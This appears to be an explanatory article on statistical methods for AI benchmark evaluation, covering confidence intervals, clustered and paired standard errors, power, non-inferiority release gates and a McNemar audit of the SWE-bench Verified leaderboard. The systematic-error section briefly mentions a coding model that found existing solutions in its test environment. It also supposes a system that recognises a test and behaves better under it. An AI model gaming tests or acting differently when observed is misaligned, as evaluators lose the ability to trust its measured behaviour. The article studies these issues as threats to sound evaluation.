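# Statistical models for comparing AI systems and certifying their evaluation results

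## Why an evaluation score is an estimate, and what a release decision needs from it

To evaluate an AI system, evaluators give it a set of questions or tasks, grade its output and report a score, usually the percentage it got right. The questions and the grading rule together make up a benchmark. Companies use benchmark scores to compare a new model with its rivals, buyers use them to choose a product, and governments use them to judge whether a system is dangerous. But the score comes from a limited number of questions and tries, and other questions or tries would have given a somewhat different score. Statisticians have long had methods for estimating the size of that difference.

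The raw material is a table in which each row holds one attempt: the system, the question, the result. An *item* is one question or task. A *trial* is one attempt by a system at one item, and a system may attempt the same item several times. Dobriban (2025), in *Statistical Methods in Generative AI*, writes the quantity behind the score as

θ = E[ℓ(X, Y\*, Y)],

the average loss ℓ over questions X with correct answers Y\*, when the system produces its answers Y partly at random. If a wrong answer costs 1 and a right one 0, θ is the system's true error rate over the whole population of such questions. Nobody observes θ. The evaluator has n items, takes the average over them, and so faces the textbook problem of inferring a population mean from a sample.

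### Random error and the interval around a score

Chance affects an evaluation score through the choice of items and through the trials. One model may beat another simply because it was lucky in the choice of questions, a possibility Anthropic (2024) raises. Results also vary between trials because language models generate text by sampling, so the same system can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next.

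Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this second source on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks. They ran twelve combinations of model, surrounding software and sampling temperature ten times each, for a total of 60,000 attempts. For each combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Scores varied even at temperature 0, which should in theory make a model deterministic, because rounding and the batching of requests on the hardware still vary. The standard deviations, 0.7 to 1.8 points, are a fairer guide to the noise than these ranges, which depend only on the two most extreme runs. Even by that measure, a two-point gain between one run of an old system and one run of a new one is about the size of the noise.

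The *standard error* is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value that arises from sampling alone. For a share p of correct answers on n independent items it is √(p(1 − p)/n). Take a system that gets 90% right on 198 items, the size of GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions and one of the few benchmarks in wide use among the companies that Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, surveyed. The standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/198) = 0.021, or 2.1 points. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a 95% *confidence interval* of about 86 to 94. Precision is expensive: halving the interval takes four times as many items, and getting it down to one point either side would take about 3,460. (The formula changes when items come in related groups or when two systems answer the same items, which is the subject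 of Anthropic's 2024 proposal.)

The 95% describes the procedure. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) explains that if evaluators repeated the study many times in the same way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. It does not mean that this system's true accuracy has a 95% probability of being between 86% and 94%. A *credible interval* does make that kind of statement, but it requires a prior, a distribution that expresses what the analyst believed before seeing the data. With a flat prior, which treats every accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally likely, the same result gives a 95% credible interval of about 85% to 93%. The two intervals nearly agree because 198 items outweigh a flat prior, though they might not with only ten items.

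An interval also covers only the variation that the analyst includes in it. *SWE-Serve* (2026), a benchmark of engineering tasks, runs each system three times and computes its interval from the spread of the three totals. This interval shows how much the score would vary if someone reran the same tasks, but not how much it depends on which tasks are in the set. (Its multiplier of 1.96 is also too small for three runs; the t distribution, which allows for uncertainty in the estimated spread, would give about 4.3.) *EpiBench* (2026), a benchmark of biological data analysis, also makes three attempts per item, but averages them before computing the interval over items, because repeated attempts at one item are not independent samples of the benchmark. Both choices are legitimate, but the first concerns performance on exactly these items and the second concerns performance on items like them.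 The US standards institute NIST formalised this distinction in February 2026 as benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy.

### Systematic error, which no interval covers

In *The Missing Error Bars in AI Research That Nobody Talks About*, Seryakov borrows a distinction from particle physics between statistical uncertainty and systematic uncertainty, which comes from hidden biases in an experiment's design. Systematic error shifts every repetition in the same direction, so averaging does not remove it.

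Some of the error in a score comes from invalid questions. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) sorts their faults into ambiguous wording, wrong answer keys, and graders that reject a correct answer because of its format. Scores can also be too high because of contamination, where public test questions leak into training data and a model has seen them before. Answers can also leak during the test. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes a coding model that found existing solutions in its test environment, which contained the project's later history. In a pilot of *SWE-Serve* without network isolation, all nine runs included requests to outside hosts.

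Evaluation results also depend on the settings used. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that rephrasing the prompt, changing the judge model or changing the temperature can move results enough to flip a ranking. Standard intervals don't account for this, and their coverage gets worse with more data, because extra items narrow the interval around the wrong value without reducing the shift. Similarly, if a system recognised a test and behaved better during it, ten thousand trials would give a very precise estimate of its behaviour under test, which could still differ from its behaviour in use.

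Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, examined 181 groups of results in which several organisations had reported the same metric. In 94 of them, the scores diverged by more than 5%. This threshold takes no account of sampling variance, so chance explains some of these divergences.

### Comparing two systems

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found the top 15 models as little as 3 points apart on benchmarks of professional work such as tax and legal reasoning. Suppose one system scores 90% and another 93%, each on a separate set of 198 items. The standard error of the difference is about 2.8 points. If the two systems were equally good, chance would still produce a gap of at least 3 points in either direction about 28% of the time. This is the *p-value*, the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real difference. By convention, researchers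 call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05. The healthcare primer warns that even a significant difference need not be real, large or practically meaningful, since a big enough sample makes a trivial gap significant.

A non-significant result is just as easy to misread. *Statistical power* is the chance that a test detects a difference of a given size if it exists. If the second system really is 3 points better, the comparison above would detect the difference about one time in five, so a non-significant result is very weak evidence that the systems perform equally well.

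Percentages are awkward for models that combine many items and systems, because equal steps do not mean the same thing everywhere on the scale and sums can exceed 100. Analysts therefore often use the logarithm of the *odds*, where the odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. A 90% success rate gives odds of 9 and *log-odds* of about 2.2. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), converts log-odds x back into a probability, which is always between 0 and 1. Moving from 50% to 55% adds 0.2 to the log-odds, while moving from 90% to 95% adds 0.75, which fits the intuition that halving a good system's failures is the greater change.

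### Three questions behind a release

An interval helps someone decide whether to release, buy or approve a system only once it is clear which question they need answered.

| Question | The data support "yes" when | Risk of a wrong "yes" | Risk of a wrong "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is A better than B? | the interval for A minus B lies wholly above 0 | paying for a gain that was luck | keeping B although A is better |
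| Is the new system no worse than the old by more than a margin? | the interval for new minus old lies wholly above minus the margin | replacing a system with a worse one | blocking a harmless or useful update |
| Is the failure rate below a limit? | the upper bound on the failure rate lies below the limit | releasing a system that fails too often | withholding one that is safe enough |

Drug regulators have used the first two for decades, under the names superiority and non-inferiority. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) uses a 95% interval to test both, which leaves a 2.5% chance of wrongly concluding in favour of the new treatment. The US FDA's guidance, *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), starts from the assumption that the new drug is worse by at least the margin and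 requires evidence against it. The margin is a judgement about how much loss is tolerable, and the sponsor must fix it in advance because anyone who picks it after seeing the results can pick one that the drug meets. In one of the FDA's illustrations, a drug is demonstrably worse than its comparator but still passes because the whole interval lies inside the margin.

Releasing an update unless a test finds significant harm, a tempting rule with software, reverses the burden of proof and can let harmful models through. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) gives an example in which the new model is truly 0.20 worse on some score, the tolerance is 0.05 and the standard error is 0.10. This rule releases the model 56% of the time, while a non-inferiority test releases it 0.08% of the time. Noisier evaluations make the rule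 easier to pass, so a developer benefits from testing less. The problem gets worse when the evaluator checks many categories of task and demands stronger evidence of harm in each to avoid false alarms. In a simulation with 32 categories, the rule released a harmful model in 99.7% of trials, against 2.6% for the non-inferiority test. That model exceeded the tolerance in only one category, and only by a tenth, so the simulation is better evidence about the rule than about how much damage to expect.

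The strict rule can also refuse a better model. When Zhang and colleagues applied it to real models that recognise handwritten digits, it kept the old model in every run, even where the new one had better average accuracy, because there were too few test cases to certify anything. The error level limits only wrong approvals, so an evaluator who wants fewer wrong refusals needs more statistical power, which requires more items or a more precise design.

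A non-inferiority claim has another weakness that a larger sample does not fix. The European Medicines Agency warns that a trial unable to detect differences makes two treatments look more alike than they are, and so favours a finding of "no worse". AI systems also look more alike than they are when both score near 100% on a benchmark, or when the grader makes many random mistakes. A superiority claim is safer in these cases because an insensitive test tends to hide a real advantage and does not create a false one.

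The third question can be answered by comparing a single system against a limit. In the 2026 paper *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, for example, a language model keeps revising a program that analyses data. Under one of the rules tested, a revision is deployed only if the upper 95% bound on its rate of false findings is within a set limit in every simulated scenario.

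Release gates used in practice combine these questions. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) describes a gate for a language-model system that handles credit cases. A change is accepted only if it significantly reduces the kind of error it was meant to fix and introduces errors in at most 0.5% of the cases the old version got right. The first condition uses the lower end of a 95% interval. The second compares the observed share with the cap and makes no allowance for sampling error, so the gate's protection against new errors is statistically weaker than its test for improvement.

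### How often evaluators use any of this

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest count. It started with 46,114 articles published from 2018 to 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, a language model screened those down to 522, and 29 expert reviewers kept 445 that introduced a benchmark. Of these, 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Only 7.0% drew their items purely at random from a defined set of tasks, which matters because the usual interval treats the items as a random sample. The reviewers' agreement was moderate (a mean kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect, on 46 articles that two people coded), so the decimals deserve little weight, but coding disagreements can't easily explain such low percentages.

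Newer, narrower evidence is mixed. *Typed Decision Models* (2026) audited 27 papers from one young line of research and found that 12 gave no interval or statistical test for their headline results. Intervals and tests are less common in benchmarks for agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with tools. *FlyAOC* (2026) lists five influential agent benchmarks published without formal intervals or tests (SWE-bench, WebArena, GAIA, AgentBench and OSWorld) and attributes this to the expense of running them.

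The omission affects rankings. *evalci* (2026) reanalysed the scores of nine language models on MMLU, a benchmark of 57 subjects, and found that 3 of the 8 gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant after correction for the number of comparisons. *Position* (Oh, 2026) checked on ten public leaderboards whether the higher-scoring model of each pair also won on most tasks, led by more than a negligible amount, and kept its lead when a few datasets were removed. At least one of these checks failed in more than half of the comparisons among top models. A pair is more likely to fail at least one of three checks than a single test, but on MMLU the failures were most common among the ten best models, which are the ones buyers look at.

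None of these counts covers company blog posts and press releases, where most people now see scores. Baack and colleagues found that these have replaced peer-reviewed papers as the main venue for reporting scores, and collected 139 model releases from 2025 alone. Bean and colleagues acknowledge that their survey misses benchmarks that companies publish without peer review. Reuel and colleagues come closest to filling the gap. They found that where a developer and an outside party had both reported a model's score on the same benchmark, the developers' entries gave none of the basic settings needed to rerun the test, and the outside parties' entries gave 16.6% of them. A reader can still roughly estimate the standard error of a percentage score from the score and the number of items, as with the 198 questions above, but cannot estimate the variation between runs or the effect of the settings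 without the developer's own records.

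## Anthropic's 2024 proposal: standard errors and paired differences

Much current practice in reporting evaluation scores goes back to a short paper from the AI company Anthropic, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), which treats an evaluation as an experiment and analyses it with formulas from other sciences. Most of the ideas were older. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) had presented evidence that many experiments in language research were too small to detect the improvements being tested. The evaluation program lm-eval already reported a standard error with each score by default, as *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) describes. Miller combined the ideas into one framework that anyone with item-level results can use.

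The paper opens with a hypothetical team choosing between two models, "Galleon" and "Dreadnought", for coding and mathematical work. Galleon leads by 2.5 points on MATH (5,000 mathematics problems). Dreadnought leads by 3.1 points on HumanEval (164 programming problems) and by 2.7 points on MGSM (250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages). The team must decide whether to choose Dreadnought because it leads on two of the three tests, and by slightly wider margins.

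### Items as a sample from an unseen population

Miller supposes that the n items in a benchmark are a random draw from an infinite, unseen "super-population" of items, over which the system's average score is μ. The score on item i has two parts:

s_i = x_i + ε_i

Here x_i is the average score the system would get on item i over infinitely many trials, and ε_i is the random difference between its score on one trial and that average. If a system solves an item 70% of the time, x_i is 0.7, and ε_i is 0.3 when the trial succeeds and −0.7 when it fails.

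By the Central Limit Theorem, the average of many independent draws follows roughly a normal distribution around μ, whatever the individual scores look like. Its standard error is

SE = √(Var(s)/n),

where Var(s) is the variance of the item scores. For items marked right or wrong, this is practically the √(p(1 − p)/n) of the GPQA Diamond example, and it gives 0.7 points for Galleon's 65.5% on MATH. The general form matters when items earn partial credit. Meta's report on its Llama 3 models used the right-or-wrong formula there too, and Miller points out that this makes the intervals too wide, since scores of 0 and 1 are as spread out as scores with a given average can be. (Critics object that the normal approximation itself fails on tests with fewer than a few hundred items.)

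### Items that come in groups

The formula assumes independent items, and many benchmarks break that assumption. DROP, a reading test, asks 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. A model that misreads a passage may miss most of its questions, so sixteen questions about one passage carry less information than sixteen about different passages. The *clustered standard error* corrects for this:

SE_clustered = √(SE² + (1/n²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} (s_{i,c} − s̄)(s_{j,c} − s̄))

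The triple sum takes every pair of items i and j within the same cluster c and multiplies their deviations from the overall average s̄. If the items in a cluster tend to succeed or fail together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If the items are unrelated, the sum is close to zero and the standard error is close to the one from the ordinary formula. If they are perfectly correlated, each cluster counts as a single observation.

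Miller computed both versions for Anthropic's own models. The last column below shows how many independent items would give the same precision.

| Benchmark | Items | Clusters | Ordinary SE | Clustered SE | Equivalent independent items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | about 1,040 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | about 2,850 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | about 700 |

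On DROP, the ordinary formula makes the score look three times as precise as it is. On RACE-H, another reading test with three or four questions per passage, the correction makes little difference. The size of a benchmark is therefore a poor guide to its precision. A reader who has only the score and the number of items can't make the correction, because it requires the item-level results and a record of which items belong together. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a plain-language companion to the paper, advises clustering on the unit the benchmark's makers selected, such as the passage.

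Evaluation software has adopted this. *Scoring Metrics*, part of the documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation program Inspect, lists built-in functions for ordinary and clustered standard errors. Inspect's default 95% interval also widens when there are few clusters.

### Repeated trials, and why lowering the temperature does not help

Because the two parts of a score are uncorrelated, their variances add. If a system tries each item K times and the evaluator averages the trials, the variance of the benchmark score is

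(Var(x) + E[σ_i²]/K)/n.

Var(x) is the *between-item* part, which reflects how much harder some items are than others for this system. E[σ_i²] is the *within-item* part, the average variance of a single trial. Repeating trials shrinks only the within-item part, while adding items shrinks both.

Miller calculates the gain from repeated trials for a benchmark on which the system's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across items. The variance between items is then 1/12. A trial with success probability x has variance x(1 − x), which averages 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. With one trial per item, the total variance is 1/12 + 1/6 = 1/4. Averaging two trials per item halves the second term, so the total is 1/12 + 1/12 = 1/6, a third less. Four trials give 1/12 + 1/24 = 1/8, half the single-trial variance. More trials cannot reduce the total below 1/12, so the variance falls by at most two thirds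 and the confidence interval narrows by at most 42%.

Repeated runs can help much less on real benchmarks. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on each of 99 recent programming problems, with two different prompts. Unlimited repetition would narrow the interval by 14% for the median model and by 23% for the model that gained most. On average, about 80% of the problems gave the same result in all five runs, so there was little randomness to average out. These figures come from one benchmark at a low temperature of 0.3, and a benchmark with more problems of middling difficulty would gain more. On this benchmark, repeating old problems gave more precision for the money than adding new ones only if a new problem cost more than generating about 3.5 answers. Verified new problems usually cost far more than that, and five runs per problem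 was the best choice when a new problem cost as much as roughly 70 to 90 answers.

The evaluator has to average the trials for each item first, as *EpiBench* does. In Zhou and colleagues' data, pooling all trials as if they were separate items made the interval for performance on new problems about half as wide as it should have been.

If a model answers a multiple-choice question immediately, the probability it assigns to the correct option is x_i itself. Using that probability as the score removes the within-item part of the variance without asking the question repeatedly. This method does not work for models that write out their reasoning first, as most of the strongest ones now do.

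Miller advises against trying to reduce variance by lowering the *sampling temperature*, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most probable word, which should remove the randomness from its answers. Miller's example is a true/false test on which the chance of success at temperature 1 is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across items. At temperature 0, the model always gets an item right if that chance was above one half and always gets it wrong if it was below. Every x_i becomes 0 or 1, and the between-item variance rises from 1/12 to 1/4. That equals the total variance of a single trial at temperature 1, so the evaluator gains no precision, and repeating items can no longer reduce the variance. Lowering the temperature can also shift the score. If the chances are spread evenly from 1/3 to 1, the average rises from 67% to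 75% at temperature 0, which overstates the model's accuracy at temperature 1.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found the same exchange between the two types of noise in real data. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, total noise was about the same at temperatures 0.2 and 0.8, but most of it was between-item noise at 0.2 and trial-to-trial noise at 0.8.

### Paired differences

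Two models that answer the same items allow a sharper comparison than two separate scores do. The evaluator subtracts one model's score from the other's on each item and treats the n differences as a single sample:

SE_paired = √(Var(s_A − s_B)/n)

Expanding the variance shows when this helps:

Var(s_A − s_B) = Var(s_A) + Var(s_B) − 2 Cov(s_A, s_B)

An unpaired comparison uses only the first two terms. The third term contains the covariance of the scores. Because the randomness in A's trial is independent of the randomness in B's, this covariance equals Cov(x_A, x_B), the covariance of the two models' average results on each item. It is positive when items that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other, and subtracting the scores then cancels the shared difficulty. If the models found opposite items hard, the covariance would be negative and the paired standard error would be larger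 than the unpaired one.

With r as the correlation between the two models' item scores, the same relation reads

SE_paired = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r·SE_A·SE_B).

On MATH, Galleon and Dreadnought each have a standard error of 0.7, and their correlation is 0.5. The unpaired standard error is √(0.49 + 0.49) ≈ 1.0, and the paired one is √(0.49 + 0.49 − 0.49) = 0.7. Galleon's lead of 2.5 points has a 95% interval of 1.2 to 3.8 (computed before rounding) with pairing and about 0.6 to 4.4 without it. Both intervals exclude zero, so pairing doesn't change the conclusion here. But it increases precision as much as doubling the number of items would, without requiring more data.

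How much agreement do real models show? Anthropic reports correlations between 0.3 and 0.7 for frontier models on popular benchmarks, which would cut the variance of the difference by 30% to 70%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) offers indirect support. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time in one large collection of results and 60% in another, about double the baseline or more, and more accurate models agreed more often. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, tried pairing on six small open models and 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. The standard error of a difference fell from about 1.6 points to 1.3, as it would have with roughly 60% more questions. Yet five of the fifteen pairs differed significantly with or without pairing.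 (Comparing more than two models also requires a correction for the number of tests.)

Wang measured the noise in comparisons for more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, once pairing removes the effect of shared question difficulty, most of the remaining noise is usually random variation between trials. Repeated trials therefore help more in a comparison than for a single score. On HumanEval, with models near 50% accuracy and one trial each, a gap must reach 11 points to be significant in an unpaired comparison. Either pairing or averaging over many trials lowers this threshold to about 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4. These measurements all come from tests with checkable answers and do not account for clustering.

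Wang also gives a rule of thumb that, with one trial per item, the paired standard error of a difference is about the same as the standard error of a single model's score. For the 198 items of GPQA Diamond and scores near 90%, that is 2.1 points, so a lead of less than about 4 points is not significant. Outsiders often have to rely on such rules because the exact calculation requires both models' results on every item. Miller asks companies to publish the paired differences, their standard errors and the correlations alongside the scores.

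### How many items a comparison needs

An evaluator can run the same formulas in advance to find out whether a test is large enough. Suppose the true difference is δ. For the result to be significant at the 5% level, the observed difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors. For this to happen 80% of the time, δ must lie another 0.84 standard errors above that threshold. So δ has to be 2.8 standard errors, and solving for n gives

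n = (z_{α/2} + z_β)² (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B)/δ².

The two z values are 1.96 and 0.84. ω² is the variance of x_A − x_B, the part of the difference that varies from item to item. The σ² terms are the two models' within-item variances, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of trials.

In Miller's worked example, ω² is 1/9, there is no within-item variance, and the team wants to detect a difference of 3 points. This requires 7.85 × (1/9)/0.03² ≈ 969 items, so Miller concludes that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000.

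The example miscalculates the paired variance, which is 1/6 − 1/12 = 1/12, not 1/9, under its assumptions of uniform difficulty and a correlation of 0.5. The correct answer is about 730 items rather than 969, which would be right for a correlation of one third. The assumption of no within-item variance makes a much bigger difference. If each model gives one sampled answer per item, the two σ² terms add 1/6 each and the requirement rises to between 3,600 and 3,900 items. So on these assumptions, a benchmark of 1,000 items can reliably detect a 3-point gap only if the evaluator also removes most of the random variation between answers to the same item.

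Many tests in use are far smaller. Miller also solves the formula for the smallest difference that 198 items can detect with 80% power, which is about 13 points with one trial per item and 7.5 with ten. These figures assume uniform difficulty, which is pessimistic for models that score near 90%. For those models, Wang's rule of thumb gives about 6 points with one trial, still twice the 3-point spread that Stanford HAI found among the top 15 models on some professional benchmarks.

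### Choosing between Galleon and Dreadnought

| Benchmark | Galleon minus Dreadnought | Paired SE | 95% interval | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | +2.5 | 0.7 | +1.2 to +3.8 | 0.50 |
| HumanEval | −3.1 | 2.1 | −7.2 to +1.0 | 0.64 |
| MGSM | −2.7 | 1.7 | −6.1 to +0.7 | 0.37 |

Galleon's lead on MATH is significant, but Dreadnought's two leads are not. Without clustering, the team would treat the 2,500 translated MGSM questions as independent, get an interval of about −4.6 to −0.8, and wrongly conclude that Dreadnought's lead there is also significant.

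Miller goes too far in writing that a careful analyst would tend to favour Galleon overall, reversing the first impression that Dreadnought is better. The intervals on HumanEval and MGSM are both wide enough to include a Dreadnought lead of 6 points or more, which would outweigh Galleon's 2.5-point lead on MATH. If the three tests count equally, the average difference is 1.1 points in Dreadnought's favour, with an interval from 2.9 points in its favour to 0.7 in Galleon's. The data support choosing Galleon for work that resembles MATH, but they don't settle which model is better overall. A team that needs to know should add programming problems and run more trials.

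The same table can be used to answer the second kind of release question, whether a replacement is worse by at most a set margin. Suppose the team already uses Dreadnought and would accept a loss of up to 5 points on any test. Galleon passes on MATH but fails on the other two, where the intervals extend to −7.2 and −6.1. If the team took "not significant" to mean "no difference", it would wrongly switch to Galleon.

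### Are benchmark items a random sample of anything?

All of these intervals rest on assuming a super-population of items, and the reason for assuming one is sound. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) applies to language models a warning that the psychologist Herbert Clark gave in 1973. One experimenter might test some nouns and verbs and find that people do better on nouns, while another tests different words and finds the reverse. Both results can be significant if each experimenter ignores how results vary with the choice of words. Treating items as a random draw includes this variation in the standard error.

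But few benchmark makers draw their items at random. In the survey by Bean and colleagues, 12.3% of benchmarks consisted entirely of items from readily available datasets, and another 27.0% consisted partly of such items. Choosing items because they are available introduces bias. For example, the AIME, a mathematics competition that evaluators often reuse, forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. Scores on it may be a poor guide to performance on problems with larger numbers.

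One can test the assumption directly by rebuilding the benchmark and checking whether the new scores fall inside the intervals. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) did this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* for a famous set of labelled photographs, following the original method as closely as they could. With 10,000 new images, sampling error should have stayed within about one point, but accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points. The most likely cause was that the new images were slightly harder because of small differences in how people had selected them. The order of the models barely changed, however, and each point of difference between models on the old set became about 1.1 points on the new one. A shift that affects all models alike mostly cancels in a comparison. Only rankings among closely matched models at the top were unreliable. The fourth-place model moved up to first,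 and the leader dropped to third.

Generating new items by computer can also change the population. GSM-Symbolic took 100 problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and produced 50 variants of each with new names and numbers. Accuracy fell, and the paper concluded that language models lack genuine reasoning. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) repeated the test on 20 of the models with an analysis that treats variants of one problem as related, and found a significant change in accuracy for only 8. The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals, which explained part of the remaining effect.

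Contamination is more serious for paired comparisons because it can raise only one model's score. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, commissioned 1,205 new problems to match GSM8K. People asked to pick the new problem out of five succeeded 22% of the time, close to the 20% expected by chance. Some models still scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, while the scores of the frontier models of the time hardly changed. A paired test on the old problems could have found a significant lead for a model that had partly memorised them.

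An evaluator can also drop Miller's assumption that the items are a random sample and make a claim about exactly these items, as *SWE-Serve* does. Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, argues that a comparison of two models on the same problems can concern only those problems. Only random variation between trials then counts as error, so the intervals are narrower and need no random sample. But if two models answer deterministically and one gets 52 of 100 true/false questions right and the other 50, the first is certainly better on this test. Wang uses a nearly identical example to show how little such a lead reveals about ability. Buyers usually want to know about their own future tasks. A buyer can ensure that Miller's assumption holds by drawing test items at random from a log of past tasks, as long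 as future work resembles the log.

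## Testing the top of the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard

Until recently, a buyer looking for a coding agent (a system that edits software on its own) would probably have started with SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark contains 500 real GitHub issues, mostly bug reports, from open-source Python projects. Three software engineers independently reviewed each task, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The agent receives the issue and the code as it stood before the fix. It solves the task only if its changes pass hidden tests, which check that the issue is fixed and that the rest of the software still works.

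The public SWE-bench leaderboard ranks agents by the share of tasks they solve. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) audits it without running any agents, because the maintainers publish which tasks each submission solved. The audit covers 254 submissions to four versions of SWE-bench, 134 of them to Verified, as they stood on 30 July 2026. On Verified, the two leaders solve 396 tasks each (79.2%), and the next six entries are within 14 tasks of them. The leaderboard numbers these entries from 1 to 8, and the audit tests whether the results support that order.

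### McNemar's test

For any two agents, each task falls into one of four groups: both solve it, neither does, only A does, or only B does. The first two groups contain no information about which agent is better. McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, therefore uses only the b tasks that A alone solves and the c tasks that B alone solves. If the agents are equally good, each disagreement is as likely to favour one as the other, like the toss of a fair coin. The p-value is the probability that b + c tosses would split at least as unevenly as b to c:

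p = 2 × Σ_{k=0}^{min(b,c)} C(b + c, k)/2^(b+c), with a maximum of 1,

where C(b + c, k) is the number of ways to choose k tasks out of b + c. The two leaders both solve 378 tasks and both fail 86. The other 36 split 18 to 18, so p is 1.

The eighth entry solves 382 tasks, 14 fewer than the leaders. Whether that gap is good evidence depends on how often the two agents disagree. If they disagree on 34 tasks, split 24 to 10, p is 0.024. If they disagree on 106, split 60 to 46, the gap is still 14 tasks but p is 0.21, because the difference between heads and tails tends to be larger in 106 tosses than in 34. The paired standard error from Anthropic's 2024 proposal also rises, from 1.2 points in the first case to 2.1 in the second. The audit could not separate the eighth entry from the leader, so they must disagree on more than 40 tasks.

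### Correcting for many comparisons

A p-value of 0.024 is fairly convincing if the evaluator planned only that one comparison. But the top thirty entries form 435 pairs, and if all thirty agents were equally good, about 22 pairs would have p-values below 0.05 by chance. In a simulation by Mandujano Reyes with four equally good models, testing all six pairs produced at least one false positive 19% of the time.

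The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests. In the simulation it cut the false positives to 4%. Holm's method is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Both methods keep the chance of even one false positive at or below 5%.

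The 24-to-10 result is not significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. If its p-value were the smallest among the 29 pairs of neighbours in the top thirty, it would have to be below 0.05/29 = 0.0017, which would take a split of at least 27 to 7. Even if it were the smallest of only three, it would not be below the threshold of 0.017.

The results of the MMLU reanalysis in *evalci* also depended on correcting for multiple comparisons, in this case all 36 possible pairs of models. After correction, 3 of the 8 gaps between neighbouring models were not significant. These gaps were 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points. Their uncorrected p-values, calculated from the published scores and the 14,042 questions, are between about 0.02 and 0.03, so all three would have been significant without the correction.

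The three gaps probably would have survived Holm's correction in a paired test. Only total scores were public, so *evalci* had to treat the models as if they had answered separate sets of questions. If the models' scores on individual questions had a correlation of 0.3, the low end of the range Anthropic reports for frontier models, all three gaps would be significant even after the correction. Differences between MMLU's 57 subjects could widen the intervals again, but "3 of 8" is best read as an upper estimate, as *evalci* acknowledges.

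### One model for the whole table

Instead of starting with separate tests on each pair, Mandujano Reyes fits a single statistical model to the results of all the systems:

s_{i,m} = μ + α_m + δ_i + γ_{i,m}

Here s_{i,m} is the score of system m on item i, and μ is the overall average. α_m is how far system m is above or below that average, δ_i is how much easier or harder item i is for every system, and γ_{i,m} is what remains. The analyst estimates a separate α_m for each system (*fixed effects*) and treats the δ_i as draws from one distribution (*random effects*), much as Miller treats items as draws from a super-population. For two systems, the model gives the same answer as a paired test.

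For more than two systems, a single F-test first checks whether they differ at all by comparing the variation between systems with the leftover variation. For the six small models on MMLU-Pro, F was 4.45 (p = 0.0005). Leaving out the item effects reduced it to 2.90 (p = 0.013), because differences in item difficulty then counted as noise. The F-test does not show which systems differ, so the analyst still needs corrected pairwise comparisons. Of the five pairs that differed significantly before correction, three remained significant afterwards.

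The model can also include the 14 subjects that the questions cover. With a random effect for subject but none for question, Mandujano Reyes got a standard error of 1.57 points for a difference, about what an unpaired test gives. Adding the question effect lowered it to 1.30, close to the paired test's 1.28. One of the three surviving pairs then missed the corrected threshold of 0.0033, with a p-value of 0.0034. So when every system has answered every item, this method adds little to paired tests with a correction. It is more useful when some results are missing or items come in groups.

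### The 29 unresolved pairs

Liu and colleagues applied McNemar's test to each pair of adjacent entries in the top thirty of SWE-bench Verified. None of the 29 pairs differed significantly, even before correction for multiple comparisons, and the smallest p-value was 0.545. In the median pair, one entry solved one more task than the other, and there were 61 tasks that only one of the two solved. Entries up to five places apart didn't differ significantly either.

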